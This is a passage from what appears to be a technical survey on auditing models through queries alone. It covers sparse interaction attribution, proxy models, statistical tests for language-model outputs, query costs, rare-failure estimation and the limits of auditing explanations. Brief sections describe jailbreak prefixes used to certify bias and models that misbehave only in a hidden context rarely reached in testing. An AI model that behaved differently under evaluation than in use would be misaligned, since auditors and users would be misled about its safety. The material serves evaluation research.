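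If there are several terms, the prober has to separate them first. Kang and colleagues choose a family of roughly K masks whose outputs she can convert into about K sums, each over the terms in one "bin". Many bins contain just one term, and she identifies these terms by querying the whole family again with extra features dropped. She then subtracts the known terms from the bins of a second family, which groups the terms differently. This leaves some bins with only one unknown term, and she can continue from those. The whole procedure takes about K·d queries.

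If the model has K terms, each involving at most t of its d features, an investigator can drop features in groups. This method, called *group testing*, began with pooled blood tests for syphilis among soldiers. It finds t members of a population of d in about t·log d tests, which reduces the total number of queries from about K·d to about K·t·log d. With 1,000 features, there are over eight trillion possible terms of at most five features each. If the model has 100 such terms, K·d is 100,000 and K·t·ln d is about 3,500, ignoring constant factors.

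Kang and colleagues prove both counts only in the limit of many features and with the nonzero terms in random positions. The basic version also requires all the other terms to be exactly zero. In real text, important terms probably cluster around the same few words rather than falling at random.

### SPEX and ProxySPEX

The Möbius expansion is very sensitive to noise. A term for ten features is a sum of 1,024 outputs with alternating signs, so independent noise in the outputs becomes 32 times as large. A Fourier coefficient is an average, which reduces noise. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier Möbius algorithm failed in practice for this reason, and uses the Fourier expansion instead.

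SPEX also sorts terms into bins, but identifies them differently. Switching a set of features in every mask, from kept to dropped or the reverse, changes the sign of any Fourier term that contains an odd number of those features. Each switch therefore gives one bit of information about the term in each bin. SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose which features to switch, so it can identify a term even if some bits are wrong. At the standard setting, it succeeds if the number of wrong bits plus the number of features in the term is at most five.

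SPEX makes 43,008 queries for an input of 1,000 words, because it uses three families of 256 masks and queries each family 56 times with different switches. The count grows only with the logarithm of the length. For inputs of eight to eleven words, however, the formula gives 16,128 queries, which is more than it would take to query every possible mask (at most 2,048).

The table gives the surrogates' R² for predicting outputs on 10,000 new random masks per input. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Each feature is a single word for movie reviews and paragraph questions, and a whole sentence for questions about several articles.

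| Task | Features | Queries | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 16–31 | about 21,500 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Movie reviews | 256–511 | 35,000–39,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Movie reviews | 1,024–2,047 | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Paragraph questions | 512–1,023 | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Article questions | 64–127 | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SPEX did better in every row, but its predictions became less accurate as reviews grew longer. These results are empirical, and Kang, Butler and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis to future work.

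*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries by using a second kind of structure. The paper found that important interactions are often *hierarchical*, meaning that if a set of features has a large Fourier term, the smaller sets made by removing one feature usually have large terms too. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this was true of more than 80% of the smaller sets on average. This was measured on terms that SPEX had recovered, so interactions that SPEX missed could have a different structure.

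Boosted decision trees learn such hierarchies well because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX queries the model on random masks, fits trees to the outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier terms exactly, without further queries. About 200 of these terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. On the same two tasks, ProxySPEX was as accurate as SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. On four datasets, its predictions were about 15% to 25% better than the LASSO's.

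These tests used between 2·d·log₂d and 8·d·log₂d queries, or about 6,900 to 27,700 for a text of 400 words (d = 400). Butler and colleagues took this formula from compressed sensing as a rule of thumb and don't prove that this many queries is enough. In a simulation with ten random interactions of five features each and no smaller terms, the trees did poorly.

### Moving the queries to a cheaper model

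If the target model is expensive to query, the prober can send most of her queries to a cheap open model, called a *proxy*. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model only once, to get its response. It then masks parts of the prompt and measures the probability of that same response under a small open model. The target needs only one query regardless of the number of features, but the attributions describe the proxy.

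On 50 short questions, this method matched human labels of the important words better than an earlier method that queried the closed model for every mask. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of labeled words it found with the share of its selected words that were labeled, was 0.51, compared with 0.37 for the earlier method. But this agreement doesn't show that removing those words would change the closed model's response.

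Picov and Goru also describe their number of masks as logarithmic, but they give no proof, and their own settings don't support the claim. The formula is c·log K, and in many of their best settings c equals the number of features. For 13 features, the best setting gives about 35 masks if the logarithm is natural, while dropping each feature in turn would take 13.

*Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the proxy only to choose which part of the text to test. The proxy ranks the paragraphs of a long document, then the sentences in the top-ranked paragraphs, and continues until a small part of the text remains. The prober then queries the target, masking different words in that part and leaving the rest of the document unchanged.

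Liu and colleagues scored explanations by how much the target's output changed after they deleted the highest-ranked words. On legal contracts with GPT-4o as the target, LIME scored zero with 1,000 queries over the whole document. The proxy's own explanation also scored zero, even with 10,000 queries to the proxy. Focus-LIME scored 0.481, compared with 0.489 when GPT-4o chose the passages instead of the proxy. So the proxy was good at finding the relevant passages but not at ranking the words within them, which is a reason to doubt explanations from a proxy alone. They tested two collections of long documents and two target models, and another proxy could overlook a passage that the target relies on. The prober can check for this with extra queries to the target that mask the passages the proxy rejected.

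### Are language models sparse in this sense?

The clearest evidence comes from inputs short enough for researchers to query every mask. *Learning to Understand* reports that for three models with about 20 features, including two language models, a few thousand of the roughly one million Möbius terms reproduce the outputs almost perfectly.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in open models that answer multiple-choice questions. It uses Möbius terms and a second kind that applies when at least one word in a set is present. The largest 3% to 5% of all these terms nearly reproduced the output for every mask. One of the questions has 13 words and so 16,384 possible terms, 3% of which is about 490. If the share stayed at 3% for 30 words, there would be 64 million important terms. A small percentage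 therefore doesn't by itself make long inputs practical to probe, because the number of important terms also has to stay small.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, put the typical number at 50 to 150 per input. But the exact calculation takes exponentially many queries, so they vary only a sample of the words in each prompt. They also found many interactions among larger sets of words that largely cancel each other out and rarely appear in other models.

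The evidence for sparse structure is weaker for long inputs. On the longest movie reviews, SPEX found about 82 terms on average, which left 29% of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.71). The unexplained part could come from a few terms that SPEX missed or from thousands of small ones.

A sparse description may also apply to only one wording of the prompt. Qin and colleagues made small changes to prompts, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the important interactions reversed their sign or changed greatly in size.

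### What a sparse fit can miss

A sparse method returns a sparse result even if the model is dense. Suppose ten of 1,000 slopes are 1 and the other 990 are 0.1. If a prober finds the ten large slopes exactly and treats the rest as zero, her estimate of the gradient is still off by 71% of the gradient's length. She may not find the large slopes, because the small ones shift each measurement up or down at random by about 3.1, three times the size of each slope she is looking for. If all 1,000 features increase by one unit together, the small slopes add 99 to the output and the large ones add 10.

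She can detect this problem with a few *held-out queries*, which she doesn't use in the fit. She draws new sign patterns, predicts each output change from her estimated slopes, and compares the predictions with the actual changes. Twenty new patterns are enough to measure the squared length of the error in her estimate to within about 30%, just as a few random directions can measure the gradient's length. In the example with 46 patterns, she needs 67 queries in total to find out whether the sparse estimate is good enough or whether she needs all 1,001.

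Held-out masks test a surrogate in a similar way. If the surrogate's prediction error never exceeds a chosen size on about 300 random masks, the prober can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all masks produce a larger error. The masks must be new because the prober may have tuned the penalty λ or the number of terms to fit the old ones.

This test doesn't cover rare masks, and the original input, which keeps every word, is one of them. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 only if 30 particular words are all present. A mask that keeps each word with probability 1/2 includes all 30 about once in a billion draws, so a surrogate could predict every held-out output correctly and still be wrong by 0.5 about the input it is meant to explain. Querying that input reveals the error, and dropping its words one at a time identifies all 30. But if the rise required 15 particular words to be present and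 15 others to be absent, both the held-out masks and these extra queries would almost certainly miss it. They would also almost certainly miss a narrow bump in a neighborhood.

### Low effective dimension

A model can also be simple without being sparse. Suppose all ten features affect the loan score, but only through one weighted sum, such as a general measure of creditworthiness. The gradient always points in the same direction, and eleven queries reveal the weights if the gradient isn't zero at the applicant's position. To look for a change elsewhere in her neighborhood, the prober only needs to vary the sum. In the earlier example with L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, three queries along this line replace the grid of 59,049 points, so the total is 14 queries.

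Paul Constantine and colleagues developed *active subspaces*, a method for models that depend on several such sums. It measures gradients at random inputs and finds the few directions in which the gradients are largest on average. A common rule of thumb is that finding k directions among d features takes between 2·k·ln d and 10·k·ln d gradients. For two directions and ten features, that is 10 to 47 gradients, or 110 to 517 queries for an outside prober. Because the method averages over inputs, it can miss a direction that matters only in a small region.

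*MeZO*, which Sadhika Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2023, benefits from low effective dimension in a different way. It fine-tunes language models without backpropagation, by shifting all the weights along a random direction and comparing the loss (the training error) at two points on that line. For a model with billions of weights, standard theory suggests that this would take billions of times as many steps as training with exact gradients.

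The step size explains why it doesn't. If g is the true gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, a step of size η along the random estimate changes the loss on average by about

−η|g|² + (η²/2)·(tr(H)·|g|² + 2gᵀHg),

where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Let ℓ be the largest curvature and let r = tr(H)/ℓ, the *effective rank*. If no curvature is negative, the expression in brackets is at most (r + 2)·ℓ·|g|², while for a step along the exact gradient it is at most ℓ·|g|². The steps must therefore be about r + 2 times smaller, and training takes about that many times as many steps. The number of weights does not appear. If r is 100, a model with billions of weights needs only about a hundred times as many steps as with exact gradients.

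Malladi and colleagues assume r is small, based on earlier studies of neural networks. Later methods also change fewer weights. In 2024, Wentao Guo and colleagues got better results by changing only 0.1% of the weights than by changing all of them.

MeZO requires control over the weights, which an outside prober doesn't have. A low effective rank also wouldn't help her measure an ordinary model's input gradient, because it doesn't make the individual estimates more accurate.

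## What changes when the model is a large language model?

Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model, which reads an applicant's file and answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether to approve the loan. The file is 2,000 tokens long and consists of 100 short passages, such as a line from an employer's letter or a note about an old debt. The prober can still change the input and watch the output, but she can no longer change the input by a small amount, and the output is now text that may differ each time she asks.

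### No small steps

A finite difference needs a small step h, but tokens are discrete. The smallest possible change to "the applicant rents a flat" is to replace one token with another. Replacing "rents" with "leases" barely changes the meaning, while replacing it with "owns" changes a fact about the applicant. The prober therefore has to decide which prompts count as near the original.

She could measure a prompt's distance from the file by counting edits. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, about 200 million prompts differ from the file in one token, and about 2 × 10¹⁶ differ in two. Most are nonsense, and some that make sense have a very different meaning. For example, deleting "never" from "has never missed a payment" is a single edit, but it reverses the meaning.

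She could instead define nearness by meaning, usually with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A reworded paragraph can then be nearer to the original than a copy with one word missing, but the distances depend on which embedding model she uses.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, combine the two. They define a token's sensitivity like a slope, as the change in the model's answers divided by the size of the change to the token, as that size shrinks to zero. Tokens can't change by such small amounts, so they replace each word with close synonyms from GPT-4. They don't divide the scores by the size of the change, so a word may rank high only because it has no close synonym.

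Masking requires no synonyms but often produces unnatural prompts. If the prober deletes "rents", the prompt becomes "the applicant a flat", and the model's answer may change because the sentence is broken. Dropping whole sentences causes fewer such problems, though a later "this debt" may then refer to nothing. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (Cífka and Liutkus, 2023) varies how much of the preceding text the model sees and tracks how its predictions change. This method leaves no gaps in the middle of the text but requires token probabilities.

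### Turning an answer into a number

Every method in the earlier sections subtracts one output from another, which is impossible with text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses *scalarizers*, functions that turn an answer into a number. Its method, MExGen, then applies versions of LIME and SHAP to these numbers.

If the model reveals its token probabilities, the scalarizer is the average log-probability of the original answer, given the changed prompt:

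S(x) = (1/ℓ) · Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x).

Here x is the changed prompt and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. Suppose the answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The average of their logarithms is −0.34. If dropping a passage lowers the second probability to 0.1, the average falls to −0.88, so the passage scores 0.54. The prober needs the probability of every token in the original answer, even those that have become very unlikely, so a service that lists only the 20 most likely tokens may not be enough.

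If the model returns only text, the scalarizer compares the new answer with the original one. The simplest version computes the similarity of their embeddings. *BERTScore* matches the tokens of the two answers by their embeddings, and another scalarizer uses a separate model to judge whether one answer implies the other. In tests on news summaries, the passage rankings from text-only scalarizers had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those from log-probabilities, with BERTScore among the closest. In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, 57% thought BERTScore explained the summaries better and 35% preferred log-probabilities. But the participants were judging how convincing the explanations looked, and could not see what the model relied on.

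MExGen saves queries by scoring whole sentences first and then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words. If the loan file has 1,500 words, scoring each word with five queries would take 7,500 queries. Dropping each passage in turn takes 101. Splitting the top three passages into a total of 45 words leaves 142 units, which take another 710 queries at the same rate, so the total is about 800.

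Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend five or ten queries per unit for their version of LIME, and drop at most two or three units at once to stay close to the original text. They tested their method, MExGen, by removing the top-ranked parts of the input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measuring how much the output changed. It did better than SHAP's standard method for text in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Dropping one unit at a time came within about 10% of the best MExGen variant in every case, so the extra queries improved the results only modestly.

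Two models also ranked the parts of the input by how much each had mattered to their own summaries. MExGen's rankings were better in nearly every comparison. For Granite-3.3, a small open model, MExGen with log-probabilities scored about twice as high as the model's own ranking. The gap was much smaller for DeepSeek-V3, at 14.1 to 13.5 on one dataset.

In these experiments, the models always chose the most likely next token, so repeating a query should give the same answer. Many commercial models sample tokens at random, so the similarity score varies across repeats of the same prompt.

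### Comparing two samples of answers

When answers are random, the prober has to compare two distributions. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) present a way to do this in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They draw k answers to the original prompt and k to the edited one, and compute an embedding of each answer. They then measure the similarity of every pair within the original sample and of every pair across the two samples. If the edit had no effect, the two sets of similarities should have about the same distribution. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical.

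They use a *permutation test* to find out whether the divergence is larger than chance would produce. Suppose the prober has five answers from before the edit and five from after. If the edit had no effect, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and all 252 ways of dividing the ten answers into two groups of five are equally likely. She recomputes the divergence for each division, which takes no further queries. If only the real division gives a value that large, the p-value is 1/252, or 0.4%. With three answers on each side there are only 20 divisions, so the p-value can't be below 5%.

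Rauba and colleagues tested this by asking models a healthcare question with an added instruction to play a role. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, changed the answers significantly. Non-medical roles, such as comedian or child, changed them significantly in five of eight tests. Smaller models didn't show this pattern. When the prompt was 800 or 900 tokens long, no role had a significant effect. The instruction may matter less in a long prompt, or the same number of samples may no longer be enough to detect its effect.

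Whether a role has a significant effect also depends on how the prober measures similarity. The four medical roles had no significant effect with one embedding model, but all were significant at the 1% level with each of three others. Replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the energy distance made all eight roles significant. A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't show that the answers stayed the same.

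The synonym method uses a similar test for every word. Its published code draws 40 answers per prompt and shuffles them 500 times. A 60-word prompt with three synonyms per word has 180 edited versions, so the method takes 7,240 calls, including 40 for the original prompt. For a yes-or-no answer, samples of 40 reliably reveal only shifts of about 30 percentage points or more. A prober who corrects for testing 60 words also needs more shuffles, because 500 shuffles can't give a p-value below about 0.2% and the corrected threshold is 0.08%.

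Rauba and colleagues found that models rarely agree on which words matter. For a clinical prompt, the correlations between seven models' word rankings ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Noise in the rankings would also lower these correlations, so the models may be more alike than they appear.

### Did the answer change because of the meaning?

Even a real change in the answers may have little to do with what the prober meant to test. Replacing "he" with "she" throughout an applicant's file changes the wording as well as the applicant's gender, and language models can be sensitive to wording alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens but keeps the meaning.

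On 919 medical questions, swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%. The difference isn't statistically significant, so it isn't evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. It doesn't rule that out either, because a comparison of this size would often miss an excess of less than four or five percentage points if the two kinds of change were independent.

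How often a model changes its answer depends on how much of the text a paraphrase alters. For one question about patient care, a small Llama model changed its answer in 6% of cases when a paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%.

Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to recheck an earlier finding that two Llama models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all for exaggerated language with the smaller model. They also compared the edits with ordinary sampling noise, using ten samples per prompt. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed an effect larger than the noise, but in 12 of those the effect was no larger than a paraphrase's. Testing only against sampling noise, as the permutation test does, would therefore have been misleading.

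The method can detect real effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed the smaller model's answer in 87% of cases. In another test, two Qwen models judged whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The drop was highly significant but almost never changed the answer, because the log-odds were usually far from zero. If they fall from 15 to 14.5, for example, the probability of "nurse" rises from about three in ten million to five in ten million. A prober who saw only sampled answers could not detect such a change, and it would hardly affect anyone's classification.

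A paraphrase may also change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison stricter than intended. In a medical history, even a small change of emphasis can matter.

### Varying the model's stated reasons

In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025) vary the reasons a model gives for its answer instead of the text it reads. They ask the model to classify a text, such as a movie review, and to report a probability, its reasons and a weight for each reason. After ten such requests, the model condenses the 50 reasons into five. They then change the five weights at random, tell the model to judge the text again using the new weights, and record the new probability. After repeating this 50 times, they fit a linear surrogate that predicts the probability from the weights.

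This takes about 62 queries, however long the review is, because the surrogate always has five features. It also gives the prober numbers she can change slightly. The size of these changes involves the same trade-off as the step h in a finite difference. Chen and colleagues estimate the best range from the curvature of the responses and discard any points outside it.

The surrogate fit poorly, explaining between 16% and 42% of the variation in the reported probabilities across three datasets and four commercial models. It did worst when the model was nearly certain, because changing the weights then had little effect. In a statistical test, 466 of 529 surrogates showed no sign of curvature, but the test could easily have missed curvature with so much variation unexplained.

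They also had a model rewrite each text slightly and asked for new weights and a new probability. The surrogate's predictions correlated with the reported probabilities at 0.70 to 0.99. Some of this correlation is expected, because a clearly positive review usually stays positive after a mild rewrite. On 13 medical case files, three physicians agreed with the direction of the surrogate's effects 46% to 70% of the time, depending on the model, while their agreement with each other was 63.5%.

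A more basic difficulty is that the prompt tells the model to use the weights. If the probability then follows the weights, that shows the model can follow the instruction, but it may have relied on something else when it first read the review. The original version of *LAMP* reported that many language models "exhibit locally linear decision landscapes". The abstract of the AISTATS 2026 version drops this claim and says the method helps assess whether a model "appears to behave consistently" with its explanations.

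### Certifying a set of prompts

The prober can also sample prompts at random from a set around the original and bound the share that leads to a bad answer, as she did for nearby loan applicants.

Isha Chaudhary and colleagues presented a method of this kind for measuring bias at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. It takes versions of a prompt that differ only in the demographic group they mention and adds the same random prefix to each. The prefix can be, for example, a string of random tokens or a mixture of known *jailbreaks* (texts that get a model to ignore its safety training). A detector then compares the model's responses and classifies them as biased or unbiased. After many random prefixes have been tested, the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives bounds on the probability of an unbiased result.

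If the prober draws 50 prefixes and finds no bias, she can be 95% confident that at least 92.9% of all prefixes in the distribution would give an unbiased result. If she finds bias for five of them, the 95% confidence interval for the unbiased share is 78% to 97%. Each prefix takes two queries, one for each version of the prompt, so testing 50 prefixes takes 100 queries. Raising the lower bound to 99% would take 367 prefixes with no biased results.

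The certificate covers only the chosen prompt and distribution of prefixes. As in the loan example, it does not protect against a user who searches for a harmful prefix. It also depends on the detector, because any bias the detector misses counts as an unbiased result.

### What a study costs

Suppose the bank's language model answers "yes" about half the time for one applicant, and the prober wants to know which of the 100 passages shift this rate by at least five percentage points. She tests at the usual 5% significance level and wants an 80% chance of detecting such a shift. For each version of the file, she needs

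n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2 · 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

answers. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the significance level and the chance of detection. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is 0.25 when both are equally likely, and the factor of 2 is there because both versions are noisy.

Dropping each of the 100 passages in turn gives 101 versions, including the original, and takes 158,570 calls. Random masks that keep each passage with probability 1/2 take only about 3,140, because every answer helps measure every passage. If each mask drops a passage with probability q, the variance of that passage's estimated effect is about 0.25/(n·q·(1 − q)), where n is the number of calls. With q = 2%, which drops about two passages at a time, the prober needs about 40,000 calls for the same precision.

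Services charge by the token, so the table assumes $1 per million input tokens. Prices vary widely between models, and the costs in the table scale in proportion to the price.

| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time | 158,570 | 314 million | $314 |
| Masks that drop about two passages | 40,000 | 78 million | $78 |
| Masks that drop about half | 3,140 | 3.1 million | $3.14 |
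| One passage at a time, with token probabilities | 101 | 0.2 million | $0.20 |

Masks that drop half the passages are about a hundred times cheaper than single deletions, partly because the prompts are half as long. But they work this well only if the effects are small and add up. If the model refuses every applicant whose file has large gaps, it will answer "no" to nearly all of these prompts and the prober will learn almost nothing. If the effects add up, at most 20 passages can each shift the rate by five points, because the rate must stay between 0% and 100%. The sparse methods of the previous section, such as ContextCite and SPEX, rely on a similar limit.

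Testing 100 passages at the 5% level also produces about five false alarms if none of them matters. The prober can keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% by testing each passage at the 0.05% level, a method called the Bonferroni correction. Rauba and colleagues recommend drawing more samples to make up for the stricter threshold. Here that takes about 2.4 times as many calls, which raises the cost to about $750 for single deletions and $7.50 for half-random masks. Comparing every deletion with a matched paraphrase would roughly double the cost of single deletions.

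One-word answers add little to the cost, but reasoning can add a lot. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each answer, at $5 per million output tokens, single deletions cost another $396 and half-random masks another $8.

Access to token probabilities saves the most queries, because a single query returns the probability of "yes" and the prober needs only one per version instead of 1,570. Even if the reported probability varied by a percentage point from run to run, one query per version would be enough to detect a five-point shift. This works only if the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the probability of "yes" depends on the particular reasoning it produced.

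A service with *prompt caching* can also reuse its earlier computation when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as a recent one, and charge less for those tokens. This helps a lot with single deletions, because the prober sends each version 1,570 times. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price, her bill falls from $314 to about $32. Caching helps very little with half-random masks, because two of them usually differ within the first few passages. The masks still cost less than single deletions, but by a factor of about ten instead of a hundred.

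## What can an auditor never establish from queries alone?

An auditor cannot prove from queries alone that a model will never fail, although a single failed query proves that it can. Tests the model passes only put an upper limit on how often it fails.

Suppose she sends n random loan files to the bank's language model and finds no unacceptable answer. By the same formula as for a change in part of a neighborhood, ln(20)/p queries would find a failure with at least 95% probability if the failure rate were p. She can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most about

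3/n,

because ln(20) is about 3. A thousand clean queries therefore leave room for a failure rate of 0.3%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million queries, which cost $6,000 at the price assumed earlier. Ruling out one in a billion costs $6 million. For a widely used model, even these rates can matter. If it answers ten million queries a day and fails once in a million, it fails about ten times a day.

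The limit also holds only if the auditor recognizes every failure. If her detector misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 answers, she will have 300 answers to check by hand after three million queries.

Measuring a rare failure rate p takes more queries than ruling it out. To get a standard error of 10% of p, an auditor needs about 100/p queries, or 100 million for a rate of one in a million.

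### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether other methods can estimate the probability of a rare output with fewer queries than random sampling. They fed random strings of tokens to small transformers with one, two or four layers, and selected output tokens that each model chose on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. They knew the true rates from running each model on 4.3 billion inputs per type of string. Each estimation method got only 65,536 model calls, so random sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

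The best methods used *importance sampling*, which makes the rare event common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose a loan model fails only for applicants with three particular traits. Each trait occurs independently in one applicant in 100, so the failure rate is one in a million. If the prober gives each trait independently to half of her test applicants, one in eight has all three. She has made each trait 50 times as common, so she divides the observed failure rate by 50³ = 125,000 and gets one in a million. A thousand queries are enough for a standard error of about 8%. But she has to know which traits matter. If she makes three others common instead, she will almost certainly see no failures and estimate the rate as zero.

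Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to choose which tokens to make more common, so an outside prober could not copy that method directly. Another method, QLD, splits the model's internal activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 real inputs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent. A prober with complete token probabilities could use only one of their methods, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. It did barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

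Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a real auditor wouldn't know. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that even the better methods had problems without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD's estimates were too high.

Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on activations. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if a score has to pass 20 levels and half of the samples at each level reach the next, the probability of passing all 20 is about one in a million. The method's estimates were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. The estimates also depended on an assumption about how often extreme activations occur. When Parulekar and Liu assumed a normal distribution instead of one with heavier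 tails, the typical loss in their tuning runs was about five times as high.

Which method is best depends on how much each kind of error matters. Wu and Hilton's loss function penalizes an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 and one ten times too high by only 1.4, and under it QLD does better than Parulekar and Liu's newer method. When Parulekar and Liu penalized both errors equally on a logarithmic scale, their method did better on all three model sizes. The rarest tokens are a weak test, because a token with a rate of one in a billion came up only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference inputs.

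Parulekar and Liu also describe a 2025 method by Jones and colleagues that an outsider could use. For each of a limited number of prompts, it estimates how often repeated sampling produces the harmful answer. It then uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk at the scale of real use. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically gives the harmful answer once in a million samples, the worst of 1,000 once in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 once in 10,000. If this pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will give it 1% of the time. Like CLEVER's estimate of the steepest slope, the forecast fails if a separate group of prompts triggers the behavior and the sample includes none of them.

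### A context the tests rarely reach

The limit of 3/n applies only if test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that behave badly only in a hidden context that is rare in testing but common in use. One of its examples is a self-driving car tested mostly without snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. In this section, ε is the probability that a test input falls in the hidden context, p is the corresponding probability in real use, and G is the extra harm the model does in that context, on a scale from 0 to 1.

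Suppose ε is 0.001, p is 0.5 and G is 1. The unsafe model's average harm in use is then 0.5 higher than that of an otherwise identical safe model. After 100 random tests, there is a 90% chance that none has reached the hidden context. In that case the auditor sees the same outputs from both models and has to give both the same estimate, so her error averages at least 0.25 over the two. Allowing for the 10% chance that a test does reach the context, her expected error is still at least 0.226. For n random tests, this argument gives a lower bound of

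(p·G/2)·(1 − ε)^n.

Srivastava's theorem for a "passive" evaluator, who draws tests at random, gives p·G/4 instead of p·G/2, so it is half as strong as this argument.

By the same sampling formula, ln(1/η)/ε random tests are enough to keep the chance of missing the hidden context to at most η. With ε = 0.001 and η = 5%, that is 2,996 tests. If the auditor could sample from real use instead, five tests would reach the context with 97% probability, because it makes up half of the inputs in real use.

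An "adaptive" evaluator may choose any input and use earlier outputs to decide on the next one. For this case, Srivastava assigns each possible input to the hidden context at random with probability ε. Every new query then has the same chance of hitting it, however the auditor chooses, and n queries hit it with probability at most n·ε. The resulting lower bound on her error is

(ε·G/4)·(1 − n·ε).

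With the same numbers, the bound is only 0.0002. It is so small because the random assignment spreads the context evenly over all inputs, so on average the context makes up only a fraction ε of the inputs in real use too. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a context that is rare in testing and common in use. That case requires whoever supplies the inputs in real use to know something about the context that the auditor doesn't.

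Both theorems assume that the model behaves exactly like a safe one outside the hidden context. Real models might give some sign of the problem elsewhere, and Srivastava notes that the bounds don't show that ordinary trained models have hidden contexts. The mathematics adds little to elementary sampling and the earlier argument about a narrow bump, but it is useful in practice because it separates ε from p. An auditor can calculate how many tests she needs for a given ε, but she can't learn from those tests how common the context will be after release.

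### Checking a provider's explanations

Some providers explain each decision to the person it affects, and an auditor may want to know whether these explanations are true. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a *local region* around an input and a simple rule that is supposed to predict the model's decisions there. For example, the bank might tell an applicant that it approves everyone whose income and debt are within certain ranges.

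The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision. The *explainability loss* is the share of all applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a threshold the auditor chooses, such as 10%. A bank could make both losses zero by giving each applicant a region that contains only her, but such explanations would be useless. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore also measure the share of the population in each region, and call the smallest share the *locality*, λ.

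The paper's auditor can't choose inputs. She receives the data, decisions and explanations of n random applicants. To check one applicant's explanation, she needs other applicants in the same region, and there may be none. If applicants were spread evenly over the ten features, a region covering 5% of each feature's range would contain one in ten trillion of them. Even with data from everyone on Earth, she would probably not find a second person in the region.

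The number of applicants she needs grows roughly like 1/λ. Suppose she wants to estimate the explainability loss to within a tolerance t, and also allows the threshold γ to be off by a fraction t. According to the lower bound, there are models and explanations for which she fails at least a third of the time if she has no more than

1/(2592·t·λ^(1 − 8t))

applicants. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a method for which the order of 1/t² + 1/(λγ²t²) applicants is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. The two bounds agree on the growth with 1/λ for small t, but their constants are far apart. For λ of one in a million, γ = 10% and t = 1%, the lower bound is about 12,800 applicants, while the method's guarantee requires about 180 trillion for a 5% chance of failure.

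An auditor might need only a few applicants per region if she combined results from many regions. Suppose that every explanation from one bank is wrong for 10% of the people in its region. At a second bank, half of the explanations are wrong for 20% of the people in their regions and the rest are always right. If she tests one applicant per region, she finds that the explanations are wrong for 10% of applicants at both banks. If she tests two, the explanation is wrong for both applicants in 1% of the first bank's regions and 2% of the second's, so pairs would distinguish the banks.

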